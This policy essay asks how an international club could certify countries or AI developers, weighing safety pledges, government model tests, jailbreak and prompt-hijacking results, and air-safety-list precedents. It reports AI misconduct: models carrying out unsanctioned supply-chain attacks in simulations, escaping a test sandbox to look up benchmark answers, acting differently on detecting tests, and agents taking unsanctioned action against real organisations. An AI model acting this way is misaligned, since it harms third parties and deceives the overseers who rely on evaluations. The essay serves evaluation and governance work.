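Safety frameworks are easy to revise. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and the second major version in October 2024. Version 3.0 followed in February 2026, and the policy was at version 3.4 by the time of METR's list. If a club had taken six months to examine version 3.0, Anthropic would have replaced that version before the club finished.

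Many revisions are harmless or useful, but some have removed the most important promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make the pledge depend on what competitors do. Reviewers complained of shifting standards and urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

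The same companies have tightened other parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind added coverage of manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and internal deployment. Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks, and Anthropic's framework includes commitments to third-party audits. A club therefore often couldn't tell whether a framework had become stricter or laxer overall. It would have to decide which provisions it cared about, and it should probably value a promise to stop above several promises to measure.

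OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best recent evidence that a company will sometimes stop without being ordered to. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes that pause and a new rule that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

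These decisions slowed OpenAI down and presumably cost it money, so they are better evidence than a signed commitment. But they came after the Hugging Face hack, while California was investigating, so nobody can say how many of them OpenAI would have made if it hadn't been worried about regulators. Outsiders also have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what went wrong and what it fixed. Before counting the shelved release in a country's favour, a club would want to see the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra and for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI did release in November.

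### When a pledge could count

The case for crediting company practice is that practice is what reduces risk, and it can change faster than law. Anthropic had a safety framework more than two years before California required one. A club that insisted on a statute would have given even the most careful developers no credit during that time.

A pledge is easiest to keep when it requires nothing. Its value depends on whether a developer would keep it when it has a dangerous model, a rival is about to release something similar, and stopping would cost billions. The retreat from unilateral pauses suggests that companies doubt they would stop in that situation. Making the promise conditional on what competitors do is understandable, but if every developer does so, one defector releases all of them from it.

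A club could change that calculation, because it has something to withhold. Suppose stopping costs a developer *C*, breaking the pledge would cost it market access worth *V*, and the club detects a breach with probability *p*. Leaving reputation aside, the developer has a financial reason to keep its word if

*p* × *V* > *C*

If stopping costs a company $2 billion and club access is worth $5 billion to it, the club must detect breaches at least 40 percent of the time to deter one. Without seeing internal records, its detection rate might be far lower. A rival that broke its own pledge would lose access too, so a pledge conditional on competitors' behavior is less likely to collapse. This assumes that the club would shut out a popular model even while its members' own firms lobbied against doing so.

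For a pledge to count that much, the developer should first have to make it legally binding. Published frameworks already have some legal force in California, which can fine developers for violating their own. In a country without such a statute, the developer could sign an agreement with the club that incorporates the framework and lets members' courts enforce it. Laws against misleading the public might also help, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show, but it is hard to call a heavily hedged framework misleading.

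The framework would also need thresholds that an outsider can check, and an auditor with a right to see the records behind them. The auditor should publish adverse findings, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Seoul's rule that companies explain changes after making them is too weak for this purpose, because a developer could loosen a threshold just as a model was about to cross it. A club could require advance notice of changes, perhaps 90 days, and apply the old version of the framework to any model already in training.

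Even these terms would bind only the developers that had accepted them. A statute applies automatically to a company founded next year, but a pledge does not, and a country could go from one careful developer to one careful and one reckless within months. A finding that rests on pledges should therefore lapse as soon as a new frontier developer appears in the country, until that developer has accepted the same terms. (Whether the careful developer should then keep its own access is a question about certifying firms separately from countries.)

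## Test results from AI models

A club could also test the models that a country's developers release, rather than examine its laws and pledges. American and British government institutes already test Chinese models, and they don't need the developer's permission when a model's weights are public. The results show how a model behaves, which the club can't learn from a statute or safety framework. The club would then have to work out how much of that behaviour is due to the regime.

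### Dangerous capability and safeguards

Testers mainly measure a model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. Dangerous capabilities are what the model can do for an attacker without restrictions, such as turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. To measure them, testers often switch off the filters that the developer runs around the model. To measure the safeguards, testers leave the filters on, send malicious requests, and try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They record how often the model complies, or how long they took to break the safeguards.

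Suppose model X can complete 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks and refuses none of them. Model Y can complete 80 percent, but its safeguards block 90 percent of attempts at misuse. A criminal would complete about 10 percent of the tasks with X and 8 percent with Y. The two models are about equally dangerous today, but only Y's developer has done anything to reduce the danger.

A low capability score does not count in a regime's favor. Nearly every developer is trying to make its models more capable, so a low score usually means the developer is behind, and it may catch up within months. The score still helps a club decide which models need scrutiny. Strong safeguards are better evidence because they cost money and sometimes annoy honest users, so somebody must have decided they were worth having.

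Some newer tests measure what a model does without being asked. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software other people rely on. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Good behaviour on such tests could count much as strong safeguards do, because both take effort to produce.

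### American and British tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. GovConExec reports that the evaluation used 19 benchmarks and that the models complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when jailbroken. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that even DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task.

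A newer Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers four kinds of safeguard test:

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, sent plainly and then with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Building attacks as an agent | 10 tasks with no openly malicious purpose | Never refused |
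| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking by hidden instructions | The best of 31 public attacks, placed in emails, calendar entries and documents | Never hijacked |

A club would draw opposite conclusions about GLM-5.2 from the first two rows. The model refused to help people who said they were criminals but helped people who did not say so, and criminals have good reason not to disclose this.

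Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws in Chrome, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, gaining the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

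K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so it resembles model X. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's output) may explain the low score. If so, the score results from a training shortcut and is not evidence of caution.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without the extra filters a hosting company might add, and warns that Z.ai's online service might give different results. This is the right test for a model that anyone can download. But China's filing rules appear not to cover published weights, so CAISI tested the version that Chinese officials had the least reason to review.

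The tester also chooses what to measure. CAISI has scored how closely Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, follows Chinese Communist Party positions, a measure that has no bearing on catastrophic risk. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. An applicant would have grounds to ask for a second tester, though none of this makes the measurements wrong.

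### Firm, limited ability or regime

A test covers one version of one product. A good result may come about because the developer is careful, because the model is too weak to do harm, or because the regime forced an improvement. The club wants to credit only the last.

Most of the evidence suggests that the strength of a model's safeguards depends on its developer. Testers for UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many malicious requests, in every system they tried. One leading model took 10 minutes of expert time to jailbreak for biological misuse, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. General capability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

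Both models came out before California's SB 53 took effect and before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so neither law was being enforced when the fortyfold improvement appeared. A club that tested only the later model might have credited the company's home regime with an improvement the company made on its own.

Differences within one country lead to the same conclusion. GLM-5.2 held up better than the DeepSeek and Kimi models that CAISI tested alongside it, although all three developers answer to the same regulators. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, also found differences when it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

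A model can also appear safe because it isn't capable enough to complete a harmful task. In an international test of AI agents described below, the agents failed about 30 percent of harmless English tasks, often for technical reasons. They may fail at harmful tasks, such as fraud, for the same reasons. A tester can correct for this by leaving out any task whose harmless version the model can't do.

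A club would need to compare many models over time to isolate the regime's effect. Suppose China added questions about pathogens to its security assessment in 2027. If models from every Chinese developer then refused more requests on that subject, but refusals didn't rise on other subjects or in other countries, the rule would be the likely cause. The country's worst result would be especially informative because a binding rule should raise it, whereas one excellent developer can raise the average alone. Even this comparison would be rough, because each country has only a few frontier developers.

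### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot noticed that its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was becoming much better at hacking as training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that nobody had set out to teach it this. The skill came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks in a later stage of training. In October 2026, Moonshot chose to remove both for safety before releasing the weights. It kept the ordinary coding tasks and measured the effect of the removal, which shows up in a test score.

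The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
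| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still solves 81 percent of the tasks. An outside tester who compared only the released models would have seen the score rise from 33 to 81 percent and concluded that Moonshot had become more reckless. Outsiders can see the restraint only because Moonshot also published the score of a version it did not release. This case is an exception to the rule against giving credit for capability scores, and it depends entirely on the developer's cooperation. The test is Moonshot's own, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

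The score also doesn't show why Moonshot made the cuts. The company says it does not want open weights to advance the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under that principle, the permitted level rises as closed models improve. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places the decision amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking, and Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington over its use of banned chips. Chinese officials may also have privately urged the company to make the cuts. The drop from 90.5 to 81 would look the same in every case, so it doesn't show that a regulator required the cuts.

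### How results vary with language, graders and settings

Government institutes have tried to measure the same models together. Ten of them, including CAISI and UK AISI, form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint exercises. The second and third had the clearest results on how much a score depends on the method:

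| | Second exercise: chat | Third exercise: agents |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Two models, ten languages, five kinds of harm | Two models, nine languages, fraud and leaks of private data |
| Safe responses, better model | 85.1% on average | About 46%, from 33% to 57% by language |
| Safe responses, other model | 73.7% on average | About 23%, from 14% to 35% by language |
| Disagreement between automated graders and people | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

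In the second exercise, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, safety in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of English overall. Jailbreaks widened the gap, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them safely. On privacy, models did worse in English than in other languages. A smaller experiment in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe answers to 75 harmful English prompts, but 35 among 375 answers to the same prompts in five other languages. A club that tested only in English could easily pass a model that is unsafe in the languages many of its members' citizens use.

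Graders affect the results as much. Testers usually have another model mark the answers because there are thousands of them. In the second exercise, the most common grading mistake was to approve an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Suppose people would judge 46 of 100 answers safe, and an automated grader wrongly approves 15 of the others and wrongly rejects 5 of the 46. It would then report that 56 percent were safe. With a pass mark of 50 percent, the model would be admitted only if the automated grader's score were used.

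Sample size adds more uncertainty. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 156 tasks once per model and language. At a pass rate of 46 percent, the 95 percent margin of error from chance alone is about 8 percentage points either way, which is wide enough to cover many of the differences between languages.

The third exercise also included hacking tests, in which the institutes changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. High values of temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of benchmark mattered most. On the easier of the two, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so the result of a single run would have depended partly on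 chance.

The institutes gave each attempt at least 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and found little benefit beyond the first million, but that finding is now out of date. By July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI were allowing Kimi K3 100 million tokens. UK AISI has since shown that raising such caps changes how capable newer agents appear. A club that wrote the 2025 limit into its rules would now underestimate the strong models it tested.

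### Other reasons a good score can mislead

Developers can train a model on a published test, or on material that contains the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private test that the developer could not have seen, CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. Developers can also train a model to resist published attacks. No public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, but when CAISI used software that searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than the closed American models were.

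A model may also behave differently once it detects a test. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed to realize it was in a simulation. Some agents then carried out the harmful task while warning against doing it in real life. Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, found that Kimi K3 recognized tests almost every time. As of December 2025, UK AISI had found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but had not caught one doing so unprompted.

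Cheating distorts scores in the other direction, because a model that copies the answers appears more capable than it is. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and Constantin notes that K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model and raised its hacking score by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on the Chrome test in CAISI's report and 24 percent in the joint report on K3 two weeks later. A report that testers found no jailbreak means little unless it also states how skilled they were and how many hours they spent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's team needed about six hours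 to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, so a team that stopped after five would have passed it.

Open weights undermine safeguard tests altogether, because anyone who downloads a model can easily remove its refusals and switch off its filters. What an attacker can get then depends almost entirely on the model's capability, which normally doesn't count in a regime's favor. Removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did, should be harder to undo than a refusal. But in October 2026, UK AISI examined this method in open protein models and found it effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training by the user).

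### Why emissions are easier to measure

Carbon dioxide emissions are a physical quantity. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide in any country, so an inspector who doubts a steel mill's reported emissions can recalculate them from its coal purchases. Two competent inspectors should get nearly the same answer, and inventing a better instrument will not change the emissions from last year's steel.

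The strength of a safeguard is not stable in this way, because it depends on the attacker as well as the model. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that resisted experts for seven hours in January could have become much easier to break a month later, even if its weights hadn't changed.

People cheat on physical measurements too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and run cleanly until it ended. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the same exhaust gases on the road. An AI tester can do something similar by using a model as an ordinary customer would, but catastrophic misuse is so rare that normal use will hardly ever reveal it.

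### What would make tests usable at a border

The tests should be unannounced. For a closed model, the club could buy access through ordinary accounts, run the tests, and compare the results with those from the version the developer submitted. It would need to keep its questions private and replace them regularly. A refusal of club access is hard to appeal when the questions are secret, so the club could publish each set after retiring it, leaving out any questions that would help an attacker.

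Members would also need a common protocol that sets the languages, the number of attempts, the graders and the minimum hours experts spend attacking each system. A safeguard standard might require that two approved teams, each working for 40 hours with the latest methods, fail to find a universal jailbreak. No system that UK AISI had tested by December 2025 would clearly have met this standard, so the club might have to start with a lower one.

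The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has made a start on common methods with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guidance sets no pass marks. It is for evaluators who work for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance covers tests that a language model often grades, and the joint exercises found a lot of disagreement at the grading step. In February, UK AISI wrote that the field had yet to settle on how to test whole systems, including the tools and filters around a model. There is some demand for common methods in China too. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence.

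Testers need access before release, especially for open-weight models. Moonshot put K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The British and American results came out on the 23rd, so a club would have had four days to object. Officials can also delay results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat inside the government for months. Early access also requires secure facilities. During one routine hacking test at UK AISI, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

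Finally, a pass should expire, and the club should retest, whenever a developer changes the weights or filters or somebody publishes a serious new attack. This would be expensive, since the network break-in test alone allowed K3 up to a billion tokens over ten attempts. If a closed model failed a retest, the developer could repair the service or the club could suspend its access, but a failed retest of an open model could affect only the next release.

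## Certifying developers or certifying countries

A club has to decide whether to certify a country and admit every developer under that country's oversight, or to certify developers one at a time, wherever they are based. Collecting more than one kind of evidence doesn't settle this, since test results describe a model and, indirectly, its developer, while laws, indices and enforcement records describe a country.

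### The case for certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose certifying countries, which they call jurisdictional certification. States would found an International AI Organization (IAIO) to examine how each country oversees civilian frontier AI. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them, and the IAIO would probably also judge results. The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for their developers, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

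The certificate would matter because members would admit only AI products whose supply chains lay entirely in certified countries, and could refuse to export specialized chips to the others. The IAIO could also make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments normally hope that others will punish a defector, but under this rule a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate. The arrangement could still collapse if a large market left and others followed.

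The main reason to certify states rather than developers is to keep developers' training methods secret. Inspectors who examine a frontier developer thoroughly will probably learn how it trains its models, and an international body could leak this to rivals. If each government inspects its own developers, it can act as a "firewall" and pass much less information to the international body. Trager and colleagues add that national regulators can respond to violations faster, and that governments would keep some freedom in how they implement the standards. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but would still have to punish violations itself.

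The proposal is modelled on oversight systems in aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses foreign governments' oversight and can bar a country's airlines if the government falls short. In shipping, audits of states by the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and inspections at ports work similarly. The model from finance is the effectiveness ratings issued by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

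Trager and colleagues argue that such systems succeed, noting that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of this improvement, so it is weak evidence that the audits work.

Certifying countries also saves less work in AI than in aviation. A national aviation authority may supervise dozens of airlines, and other countries can learn something about all of them from one good audit of the authority. Each country has only a few frontier developers, so the club would have to read their files anyway to find out whether the regulator does its job.

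### The case for certifying developers

There are so few frontier developers that a club could examine each one directly. American and British institutes already test individual models, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can get access to a developer's internal systems if the developer agrees. A careful company would then not lose its customers because its government had failed to pass a law. The club could also refuse one company without declaring a country's oversight inadequate, which would be a much more serious diplomatic step.

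Existing law already places duties on individual developers. The EU AI Act's duties apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is established, so the AI Office could send its August requests for documents to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. California's SB 53 does not mention a developer's nationality either. A developer certificate would add a decision before sale, but it could use many of the same documents.

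The secrecy objection is weaker for a club of allies than for a global organization, since allies can agree on inspectors they all trust, but it remains serious for an applicant from a rival country. A Chinese developer might accept tests of its finished model and still refuse to let American inspectors see its training methods.

### How the EU air safety list combines the two

CBAM works at both levels, exempting a few countries and otherwise crediting what each plant paid. The EU air safety list is similar, but it restricts access instead of adjusting a charge. An airline under a full ban may not fly to the EU or through its airspace. After the June 2026 update, the list banned 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Of these, 126 were banned because the 16 countries that had certified them had inadequate oversight,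 according to Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) allows the Commission to ban one airline or every airline certified in the same state. An annex sets out the evidence it should consider:

| Subject | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| The airline's safety | Serious faults that inspectors find on aircraft at airports; accidents that point to deeper weaknesses; another country's ban |
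| The airline's response | Late or evasive answers; an inadequate plan to correct faults |
| The state's oversight | ICAO audits; refusal to cooperate with European authorities; inability to enforce safety standards |

The European Commission (2022) explains that all of a country's airlines can go on the list if that country's authorities cannot meet their international oversight obligations, though the annex does not tie each kind of evidence to one kind of ban.

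In June 2026, the European Commission made aviation safety decisions about both individual airlines and whole countries. It banned Air Express Algeria, where experts had found serious safety problems, but no other Algerian carriers. It also cleared every airline from Kyrgyzstan because the country's oversight had improved (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1144* (2025) describes how the EU went from banning one Tanzanian airline to banning all of them within six months. In December 2024, the EU banned Air Tanzania, the national carrier. That month, European experts visited the country's aviation authority and two other airlines. They found that the authority had too few qualified inspectors and issued airworthiness certificates without enough checking. They concluded that it should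 have caught many of the faults they saw at one of the airlines. At a hearing in May 2025, the authority presented its staff shortage as solved, though it had only recruitment plans to support this. The Commission banned all Tanzanian airlines the following month.

The same regulation banned every Surinamese airline. The visiting experts had sampled three airlines and found the same or similar critical faults in all of them. The national authority had recorded many of these faults for years without getting them fixed. The sample did not include a fourth airline, Surinam Airways, but the EU's aviation safety agency had audited it separately and found similar problems. An AI club could sample developers in the same way, although there would often be no fourth developer to check.

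The Commission has to judge when a pattern is bad enough. In 2025 it had significant concerns about Iraq's reforms, but kept its ban to two airlines, Iraqi Airways and Fly Baghdad.

The EU did the opposite with Angola, banning the whole country but making exceptions for good airlines. The ban began in 2008, and by 2019 two carriers were fully exempt, including the national airline, TAAG. An April 2025 audit of TAAG found serious violations and showed that Angola's own oversight was incomplete and below international standards. TAAG kept its authorization after submitting a plan to correct the faults, but the Commission asked Angola's regulator to a meeting in February 2026 where it might reconsider both exemptions, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025). The Commission was still consulting Angola's authorities and airlines that June,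 according to the recitals in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026). An exempt company therefore needs continued monitoring, particularly when its home regulator is weak.

### Complaints about collective bans

Airlines have long objected to bans on whole countries. In 2011 the EU banned Mozambique's carriers, including the national airline, LAM. The African airlines' association said LAM had a flawless record since 1989. A Brussels source replied that LAM had left questions about maintenance unanswered, according to ATC News' *Aviation news update*. Both claims could be true, because a small airline can go decades without an accident while neglecting maintenance. The association also accused the EU of using the list to win passengers for European carriers. The next year Tony Tyler, the head of the International Air Transport Association, criticized blacklisting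 every operator from a country, according to AIN's *IATA Slams ‘Misguided’ EU Over Safety Blacklists* (2012).

The Commission's defence is that governments under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. Kyrgyzstan's airlines have since spent almost 20 years under a collective ban, which suggests that improvement can take a very long time. But banning a single airline may achieve even less. The EU banned Suriname's Blue Wing Airlines in 2010 and left other Surinamese carriers free to fly to Europe, and in 2025 its experts found that defects ICAO had identified in 2009 were still there. Two countries are limited evidence, but it makes sense that a government will do less for one small airline than for its whole industry.

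### Four developers, two approaches

An AI club would face the same choice with developers. Suppose there is a careful and a careless developer in a strict state, and another of each in a lax state. If the club's assessments are accurate, the results are as follows:

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict state | Both approaches admit it | Certifying countries admits it; certifying developers excludes it |
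| Lax state | Certifying countries excludes it; certifying developers admits it | Both approaches exclude it |

Certifying countries leads to two kinds of error. It admits careless developers from strict states, which exposes people in the club to each such developer until its regulator catches it. It also excludes careful developers from lax states. An excluded developer bears most of the loss, but its would-be customers lose too, and so does everyone else in the club if its model was safer than those on sale there.

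Certifying developers produces no errors in this table only because the table assumes perfect audits. Suppose instead that the club's auditors pass every careful developer and catch 80 percent of careless ones. In the lax state, 50 of the 100 hypothetical developers are careless. The auditors pass 10 of these along with the 50 careful ones, so one certificate in six is a mistake.

The strict state starts with the same mix, but its regulator keeps 35 of the 50 careless developers off the market before they apply. The auditors catch 12 of the remaining 15. Only three of the 53 certificates are mistakes, or about one in 18, although the audit is the same. A certificate is therefore better evidence when the developer's home regime is strict. The advantage shrinks if the auditors and the regulator rely on the same test reports, because they will tend to miss the same faults.

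A strict regulator also monitors developers between audits. If a developer in a lax state dismissed its safety team the day after being certified, its home government might not object.

The two approaches also give governments different incentives. If a careful developer in a lax state cannot sell to the club, it has a reason to lobby for better laws, and it may be one of the country's most influential companies. If the club certifies that developer directly, that reason largely disappears. A careless developer in the same country then stays unregulated, and its model can still do harm inside the club. But certifying only countries shuts the careful developer out of the club's market because of laws it may have no power to change. Kyrgyz airlines had to wait nearly two decades, and few AI companies could survive that long without major markets.

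### Developers that move or split their work

A badly run airline might look for a country that certifies airlines easily. The EU therefore counts it as evidence of weak oversight if an airline has its principal place of business outside the state that issued its operating certificate.

An AI developer's principal place of business is harder to identify, because the developer might be registered in one country, employ its researchers in a second, rent chips in a third and store its weights in a fourth. Trager and colleagues would require any AI used in developing a product to have been trained in a certified jurisdiction. This rule would catch a company that moved its training runs to a lax country, but not necessarily one that moved only its safety team or the people who decide on releases. A club that certifies countries should probably require a certificate from every country where the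 developer trains models, stores their weights or decides to release them.

A developer certificate follows the company if it moves, which solves part of the problem. But the company could have an uncertified subsidiary do the riskiest training and then take over the finished model. The certificate should therefore name the model, every entity that helped train it, and the sites they used, and a major move should trigger a new audit.

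Splitting a project between countries can also hide it from regulators. If the rules cover data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips, a developer that needs 1,500 could use 750 in each of two countries and stay below the threshold in both. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring data centres to report customers who train frontier models, which would help regulators see that the two halves belong to the same project. The regulators would still have to share their records, and a country outside the club might refuse.

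### Products built on another firm's model

Many companies sell software that relies on another developer's model. Suppose a firm in a certified country sells a medical assistant that sends its questions to an uncertified developer's model abroad. Under Trager and colleagues' import rule, the club would refuse the assistant. Officials enforcing the rule would have to know which model the assistant used, but the firm could quickly switch models without changing anything the customer sees. China already requires products built on a filed model to display that model's name and filing number. A club could require the same, penalize false labels and occasionally check sellers' records.

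The reverse case is less worrying. When the EU banned LAM, the airline kept its Lisbon route by hiring a Boeing 767 and its crew from the Portuguese carrier euroAtlantic, an arrangement known as a wet lease, according to Aviation Report's *African airlines say they are 'being progressively destroyed' by EU blacklist* (2011). LAM could sell the tickets because an approved company was operating the flight. EU law also prevents a banned carrier from getting round its ban by leasing its aircraft to somebody else for use in Europe.

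A small company that calls a certified developer's model over the internet is in much the same position as LAM, provided that the developer keeps its filters on, so it should not need its own certificate for frontier risks. If it downloads the weights and runs them itself, the club should treat it as the operator, like an airline that leases an aircraft without a crew. Customers can also weaken a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) found that ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undermine the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. A certificate for a hosted model should therefore exclude versions that customers have fine-tuned, unless the developer retests them.

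### Open weights with no seller to refuse

Barring a company from selling a model does little once the model's weights are public, especially since tools for running smaller models on an ordinary computer are easy to get. The developer may also have no office, customers or revenue in the club, and so nothing to lose there.

The club could regulate companies that host the model or build it into products. That would reach hospitals and banks, which need suppliers they can hold responsible, but not a criminal with a private copy. Rules for people who modify models have gaps too. Gomes points out that EU guidelines give a person who modifies a model a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and that removing safeguards takes too little computation to count as significant.

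Gomes argues that restricting open models may push their users towards unmonitored services, and proposes building controls into chips instead. The evidence for this shift is mostly indirect, such as chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited chatbots. But the argument is persuasive for poorer countries, which can often adapt an open model but not afford to train one. A club that excluded open models would have to consider what those countries would use instead.

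For the most dangerous models, someone has to intervene before the developer publishes the weights. A developer with valuable sales in the club might withhold them to protect its certificate, but if it has no such sales, only its home government can reliably stop it. Open weights are therefore the strongest argument for placing some requirements on the home government.

### Orders from a developer's own government

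A government can also make a company unsafe after it has passed an audit. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the EU added 20 Russian airlines to its Air Safety List in April 2022 and another in June. Russia had put foreign-owned aircraft on its own register, and the airlines were flying them without valid airworthiness certificates. The European Commission (2022) insisted that the listing was a safety decision and not another sanction. Even an excellent audit of an airline's maintenance the year before would not have predicted this problem.

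A government could secretly order a domestic AI developer to hand over model weights, weaken a safeguard for the intelligence services or keep quiet about an incident. The law might forbid the developer to tell the club. The developer's safety framework would look the same as before, and so would its test results if the government had changed only its own copy of the model. Certifying the country might not expose a secret order either, but it would let the club examine what the government can legally demand and whether a court can stop it.

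### When a developer needs a minimum from its state

A club could certify a developer with almost no reference to its government if the model is closed, runs on servers inside the club, and has a certificate that expires within months. Inspectors could test the service and read its logs without anyone's permission abroad, and the club could shut it off within hours. Most frontier developers would not meet these terms, because they keep their weights, researchers and safety records at home. They would need a minimum guarantee from the state, which could be much less than a finding that the whole regime is comparable:

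- The law must allow the club's inspectors to enter, and allow the developer to report incidents to them.
- Some authority must have the power and the staff to stop a dangerous release, including the publication of weights.
- The government must agree not to order changes to a certified model without telling the club.

The United States and China both have the power to stop a release, but either might refuse the last condition on national security grounds. The club also could not easily verify that a government was keeping its word. The club could ask developers to confirm every month that they had received no such order, and suspend the certificate if a confirmation did not arrive. This would work only in countries where the government cannot force a company to lie.

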